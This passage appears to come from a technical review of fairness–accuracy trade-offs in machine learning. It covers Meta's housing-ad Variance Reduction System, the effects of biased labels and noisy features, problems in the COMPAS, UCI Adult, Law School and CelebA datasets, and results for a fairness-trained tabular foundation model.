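One large company has already deployed a system that can level down. In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in how it delivers housing ads. It agreed to bring the mix of people who see each ad closer to the mix who could have seen it, and built a "Variance Reduction System" that adjusts the advertiser's bids while the ad runs. The settlement measures the remaining difference like this:

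variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual views|

The eligible shares are weighted by how many ads each person usually sees. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance by sex of at most 10%, and 81% must have a variance by race of at most 10%. The formula doesn't depend on how many people see the ad. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, showing the ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero.

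Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for one ad in each pair. They advertised things such as golf, hair products and university courses, and switched the system on by labelling an ad as housing. Each ad ran for a day with a budget of $20.

The system did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% for all 18 ads tested without it and below 10% for all 18 tested with it. But the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost advertisers 12.0% more. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product ad that would normally go mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of the ad. These four results could partly reflect different competition from other advertisers, because there were only six comparisons and each ad in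 a pair went to a different random audience.

The audience could be balanced without making it smaller. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 equally between four separate ads, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. They recommend measuring people reached instead of views, and requiring that the total not fall.

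### What people consider fair when groups differ

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to judge imaginary cancer-prediction systems. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, with three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7:

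| System | Race A | Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Difference kept | 88% | 78% |

The 28 questions varied the two accuracies and the amounts of data. When the separate models were equally accurate, or the question did not give their accuracy, participants preferred systems with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought the system that kept the difference was fairer. They seem to have taken the difference as a sign that one group's cancers were harder to predict.

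Tong and colleagues are inconsistent about how data imbalance affected participants' judgments. In the abstract, they write that participants were especially willing to keep a difference that matched an imbalance in the data, but in the introduction they write that differences due to imbalanced data were less acceptable. The two accounts imply opposite remedies, since a hospital can collect more data but cannot make a cancer easier to predict.

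The participants came from a university's engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn, and answered in the winter of 2023–24. Patients and the general public might answer differently. None of the three systems brought both groups down to 78%, so the study doesn't directly show how people would judge pure levelling down.

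## What accuracy means when the labels are doubtful

All the accuracy figures so far measure agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels are wrong more often for one group, a fairer classifier can be right about more people and still score worse on the test set. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from American health care, where a widely used algorithm rated patients' health risks using the cost of their care as the label. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score, and predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this.

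### How a gain in accuracy can look like a loss

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that the conflict between fairness and accuracy may not be real. They assume that the groups have the same true base rate and that the labeling is biased against one group. A classifier that gives the groups different shares of positive predictions must then be wrong about at least one of them, so closing this demographic parity gap could make it more accurate. Greater accuracy isn't guaranteed, because random guessing also has no gap.

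Suppose an employer learns from past hiring decisions in two groups of 1,000 applicants. In each group, 520 applicants are qualified, but past recruiters wrongly rejected a random quarter of the qualified applicants in group B. The features sort applicants into three bands:

| Band | People in each group | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified, group A | Recorded as qualified, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
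| Strong | 400 | 90% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Middle | 200 | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Weak | 400 | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |

The baseline classifier accepts the strong and middle bands in group A. In group B it accepts only the strong band, because the middle band's recorded chance is below one half. The cheapest way to close the gap is to accept group B's middle band as well:

| Classifier | Demographic parity gap | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
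|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 points | 79.5% | 82% |
| Fair | 0 | 78.5% | 84% |

Accuracy measured on a test set would fall by one point, a loss about as large as many in earlier sections, even though true accuracy had risen by two points.

Biased labels distort the equalized odds gap too. The fair classifier has a true false-positive rate of 25% in both groups, but its measured rate in group B is 39%, because some of the apparent false positives are qualified people wrongly labeled as unqualified. The measured true-positive rates are still correct, since removing a random quarter of the positives doesn't change the rate among the rest. Equal opportunity is therefore a safer measure than equalized odds for this kind of bias.

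Stronger bias can reverse the result. If recruiters had rejected 40% of the qualified applicants in group B, the recorded chance in its middle band would be only 36%. Rejecting group A's middle band would then lower measured accuracy less than accepting group B's, so a program that maximises measured accuracy would close the gap that way. True accuracy would fall from 82% to 80%, and nobody in group B would benefit. Enforcing demographic parity can therefore change the decisions for the wrong group, even when the labels are biased and the true base rates are equal.

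### Experiments with simulated bias

Few datasets contain both a biased label and the true one, so Wick and colleagues simulated the bias. They generated some datasets from scratch. For others they used the COMPAS records, treated re-arrest as the true label, and added label bias with a probability they controlled. They made one version of COMPAS with its original base rates and another in which they removed records until the two groups' base rates were equal.

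The experiments compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones. The first fair classifier used the reweighting method of Kamiran and Calders, the second used a penalty on the squared difference in average scores, and the third calculated the same penalty on unlabelled records instead of the training data. Each experiment was repeated ten times, and utility was measured with a version of the F1-score.

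When the true base rates were equal, the fair classifiers predicted the true labels more accurately than the ordinary one, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. They were sometimes less accurate on the biased labels. When the difference in COMPAS base rates was real, fairness made predictions of the true labels worse when little bias was added, and improved them only when the added bias was large. This last experiment is the most informative, because in the others, the groups' base rates were equal by assumption. None of the experiments is evidence that the actual COMPAS labels are biased, since re-arrest was used as the true label.

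In the NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. Another suspected that the paper was attacking a straw man, since many prominent papers already state that fairness lowers accuracy only when accuracy is measured on biased data. This reviewer also noted that an earlier paper had simulated label bias in a similar way, but later conceded that confusion about accuracy might be more common than they had thought. According to the final decision, NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers were dissatisfied with its technical contribution and experiments. Favier and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lenders and Calders, which used a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels, as confirmation that measured accuracy can mislead.

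### Noisy features instead of wrong labels

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption. They assume that the labels are correct but that the features describe one group less precisely. For example, an exam might separate strong from weak candidates less clearly in a group that had worse schooling.

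In their numerical example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, people with a negative label average 0 and people with a positive label average 4. In the other group the averages are 1 and 4, so the two curves overlap more. Half of each group has a positive label. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. (The paper prints 1.5 for the second, which must be a slip.)

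Dutta and colleagues measure the overlap with Chernoff information, an approximation of how quickly errors become rarer as the curves move apart. The ordinary error rates are easier to read:

| Group and cut-off | Positives missed | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Other, 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Other, 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |

A cut-off of 2 for both groups satisfies equal opportunity but lowers the second group's accuracy by 2.4 points. If the negative cases in that group averaged 0, as they do in the privileged group, the same cut-off would be the best one and accuracy would be 97.7%. Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal" data always exists under their assumptions.

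The theorem doesn't show that the real world would look like the ideal data without past discrimination. The paper constructs that data so that the fair classifier is optimal on it, and concedes that many different versions would do. The labels in the example are also correct, so the 2.4 points are real errors. An employer who lowers the cut-off will hire more people who can't do the job, even if the cause is a bad exam.

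Their practical advice to collect more informative features is better. They add a second test to the example, on which the second group's negative cases average 1 and its positive cases average 2. With both tests, the group's best accuracy rises to 94.3%, and its accuracy under equal opportunity rises from 90.9% to 92.7%. The loss from fairness shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.6. A new feature helps only if it adds information about the label that the existing features don't contain.

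### What the data can rule out

The main objection to the biased-label argument is that nobody can check its assumptions from the data alone. In the hiring example, the records would be the same if every label were correct and only 39% of group B were qualified. The fair classifier would then lose one point of true accuracy. Some differences in base rates are real, and treating them as recording errors makes predictions worse.

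Favier and colleagues show that the data can sometimes rule out a particular explanation. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. If a quarter of a group's positives have the wrong label, nobody in that group can have a recorded chance above 75%, however strong their features. The most confident predictions therefore limit how much bias there can be:

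1 − (1 − b)/n ≤ true base rate ≤ b/m

Here b is the group's recorded base rate, m is the highest recorded chance of a positive label for anyone in the group, and n is the highest recorded chance of a negative one. In the hiring example, this gives a true base rate between 47% and 58% for group A and between 34% and 58% for group B. The two groups could therefore share any true base rate from 47% to 58%, or their true rates could differ.

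In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, the ranges of possible true base rates for men and women do not overlap. All the men with a doctorate have a positive label and all the men with only a bachelor's degree have a negative one, so the men's labels cannot be biased in this way and their true base rate is 71%. The women's true base rate is at most 41%. Label bias could still explain the data if fairness meant that men and women with the same degree had the same chance of a positive label, rather than that men and women had equal base rates overall. The test also requires the true probability of each recorded label, which no real classifier has, and Favier and colleagues admit that their conditions are too strict to use directly.

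People missing from a dataset cause a different problem. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in group B never enter the dataset. Then only a third of group B's members in the data are qualified. On this data, a perfect classifier would give positive predictions to half of group A and a third of group B, and closing the gap would add errors. Wick and colleagues saw this in their simulations, where two fair classifiers overcompensated. The one that used unlabelled records did not, because those records had no selection bias.

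In theory, Kamiran and Calders' reweighting method exactly reverses one kind of selection bias. But it did worse than expected when Favier and colleagues tested it with random forests, and they have no theoretical explanation. They also point out that undoing either kind of bias amounts to choosing different cut-offs for the groups. Since several explanations usually fit the same data, we cannot tell from the data which cut-offs are right.

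### COMPAS: arrests and a processing error

The COMPAS label records arrests, not crimes. If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group, that group will have a higher base rate even if both groups reoffend equally often. Wick and colleagues add that the records reflect policing in one Florida county over a short period.

The range test cannot determine whether Black and white defendants reoffend at equal rates. With the recorded base rates, the ranges for the two groups overlap as long as no defendant's recorded label is more than about 87% certain. That condition is plausible for a dataset on which classifiers are only about 66% accurate. If it holds, the records are compatible with equal rates.

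The COMPAS file also includes 998 people who should not be in it, all with positive labels. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified the error by counting defendants by the date on which the tool scored them. ProPublica collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so a two-year follow-up is possible only for people scored by April 1, 2014. ProPublica dropped people scored after that date if they had not been rearrested, but kept them if they had.

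| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Re-arrest rate, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Re-arrest rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Re-arrest rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the COMPAS tool | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of always predicting no re-arrest | 54.9% | 63.8% |

Barenstein stresses that the error hardly changes the tool's accuracy or ProPublica's main finding. The false-positive rates, 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, are the same in the original and corrected files, because the correction removes nobody with a negative label. The difference in base rates is also about the same, so the base-rate bound barely changes.

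But on the corrected file, the tool's lead over a constant guess falls from about 10 points to about 2. (This counts medium scores as positive predictions, and a stricter cut-off might do better.) Fairness-aware training loses 1.3 to 1.7 points, which would be a small part of a 10-point lead but most of a 2-point one. The correct comparison would use classifiers retrained on the corrected file, whose lead is probably between the two.

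The error also shifts the classifier's probabilities. The file has 1.44 times as many re-arrested people as it should, with the number of other people unchanged. If the extra people resemble the other re-arrested people, a defendant with a true 41% chance of re-arrest appears to have a 50% chance. A classifier trained on this file and using a 50% cut-off therefore predicts re-arrest for some people who will probably not be re-arrested. The file overcounts re-arrested people by a similar factor in both groups, about 1.4 for Black defendants and 1.5 for white defendants, so the error doesn't obviously favour either.

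Some researchers, including Cruz and Hardt, now avoid the dataset.

### UCI Adult: where to draw the line

The UCI Adult label records whether a person's reported income exceeds $50,000. The range test makes equal true base rates very unlikely here. Some men, such as teenagers, almost certainly earn less than $50,000, so men's true rate can't be much below the recorded 31.2%. For women to have the same true rate, no woman's recorded chance of a high income could exceed 37%. Yet ordinary classifiers predict a high income for about 8% of women, which implies a chance above one half for each of them. Whether or not the women in this survey should have earned less than the men, they did, and a lender who needs to know an applicant's actual income cannot treat the difference as a labelling error.

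The cut-off of $50,000 is more arbitrary, and moving it would change the difference in base rates. The dataset doesn't include exact incomes, but a rough model shows the effect. Assume that, on some scale, men's and women's incomes follow bell curves of equal width, placed to match the recorded base rates:

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
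| $50,000 | 31.2% | 11.4% | 19.8 points |
| High enough to exclude 98% of women | 9% | 2% | 7 points |

The base-rate bound equals this difference, so the same people with the same pay gap could produce a severe or mild conflict with demographic parity, depending on the cut-off. The cut-off also affects how hard the labels are to predict. An accuracy loss on UCI Adult therefore applies to one income threshold in 1994 and may not hold for income prediction in general.

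### Law School and CelebA: selection and opinion

The Law School data covers only students who were admitted to a law school. Admission depends heavily on test scores and grades, which are also the main features in the dataset. This selection is more complicated than the kind Favier and colleagues analyse, where the chance of being in the data depends only on group and label. A classifier trained on these students may predict poorly for applicants the schools rejected, and we cannot tell from the data how many of those applicants would have passed the bar.

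It also matters which exam result the label records. If the 95% pass rate in Langenberg and colleagues' version counts later attempts, and its students are similar to those in the usual version, more than half of the people labelled as failures in the usual version eventually passed. States also set their own exams and pass marks, so equally capable students could get different labels.

The CelebA label "attractive" records the annotators' opinions, not an underlying fact that a fairer classifier could predict better. Other annotators would have given different labels. A classifier can predict those opinions accurately, but it makes no sense to say that biased labels hide its true accuracy without some further standard of attractiveness. The lower base rate for men could reflect the annotators' taste or the choice of photographs.

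"Blond hair" is closer to a fact, but small labelling errors can matter a lot because blond men are rare. Men appear in about 40% of the images, and recorded blond men in about 0.9%. If annotators wrongly labelled just 1% of the other men as blond, those men would make up more than 40% of the recorded blond men, and a classifier that labelled every man correctly would be marked wrong on all of them. There is no evidence that the error rate is this high, but even a much lower one would distort the equal opportunity gap.

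### The census tasks meant to replace UCI Adult

In 2021, Ding, Hardt and colleagues proposed a set of replacements for UCI Adult in *Retiring Adult*. They built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which Cruz and Hardt later used as well. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a newer kind of classifier on 120 such tasks. They combined five questions with three sensitive attributes (sex, race and age) and eight states. The questions are whether a person:

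- earns more than $50,000,
- has a job,
- has public health insurance,
- lives at the same address as a year ago,
- commutes for more than 20 minutes.

The labels are reported facts rather than arrests or opinions, although the income task keeps the same cut-off. Each task has roughly 3,500 to 12,000 records from 2018, with a fifth set aside for testing.

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many different tables. A bank can give it labelled records as examples, and it predicts the labels of other records without further training. Kenfack and colleagues' version, FairTFM, was trained on 300,000 artificial tables. For each table, the training program picked a random column as the sensitive attribute and used the gradient reversal described earlier to train the network against an adversary that tried to predict that column. The bank has to supply the sensitive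 attribute for the example records, but not for the people it wants predictions about.

Kenfack and colleagues also tested models on 12 tasks from six older datasets, including all four covered here. The table shows averages, with gaps in percentage points. TabPFN-2.5 is a leading foundation model with no fairness objective, XGBoost is a form of gradient boosting, and λ is the strength of the fairness objective.

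| Model | Census: accuracy | Census: demographic parity gap | Census: equalized odds gap (larger) | Older tasks: accuracy | Older tasks: demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 79.3% | 9.7 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 78.0% | 10.0 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 | 75.2% | 4.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 7.6 | 73.4% | 2.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 | 70.8% | 1.1 |

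Smaller gaps come with lower accuracy on both sets of tasks, but the gap is harder to reduce on the census tasks. At λ = 25, FairTFM is about 8 points less accurate than TabPFN-2.5 on either set, yet its demographic parity gap is 89% smaller on the older tasks and only 51% smaller on the census tasks. This suggests that results on the old datasets may overstate how much of a gap a method can remove.

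These figures overstate how much the fairness objective reduces accuracy, because FairTFM is a much smaller network than TabPFN-2.5 and would probably be less accurate even without that objective. In a more even comparison on ten tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same design and had smaller gaps.

FairTFM's strongest setting, λ = 25, is hard to recommend, though. If the older datasets have their usual base rates, always predicting the more common label would be roughly 74% accurate on those 12 tasks. FairTFM is only 70.8% accurate at this setting, so a constant guess would be more accurate and perfectly fair by these measures. FairTFM's scores are still informative, with an AUC of 0.737 compared with 0.5 for a constant guess. Different cut-offs would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but might also widen the gap again.

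Kenfack and colleagues also report that FairTFM left much smaller gaps than XGBoost trained with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction. On the older tasks, the reduction lowered XGBoost's demographic parity gap from 10.0 points to 6.2 at best, and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. But changing the permitted gap had almost no effect. The strictest limit they tried, 0.01, left a gap of 6.8 points, and a limit of 0.9, which should allow almost any gap, left 6.6. The setting they varied may not have controlled the limit. If so, the comparison doesn't show what the reduction can do.
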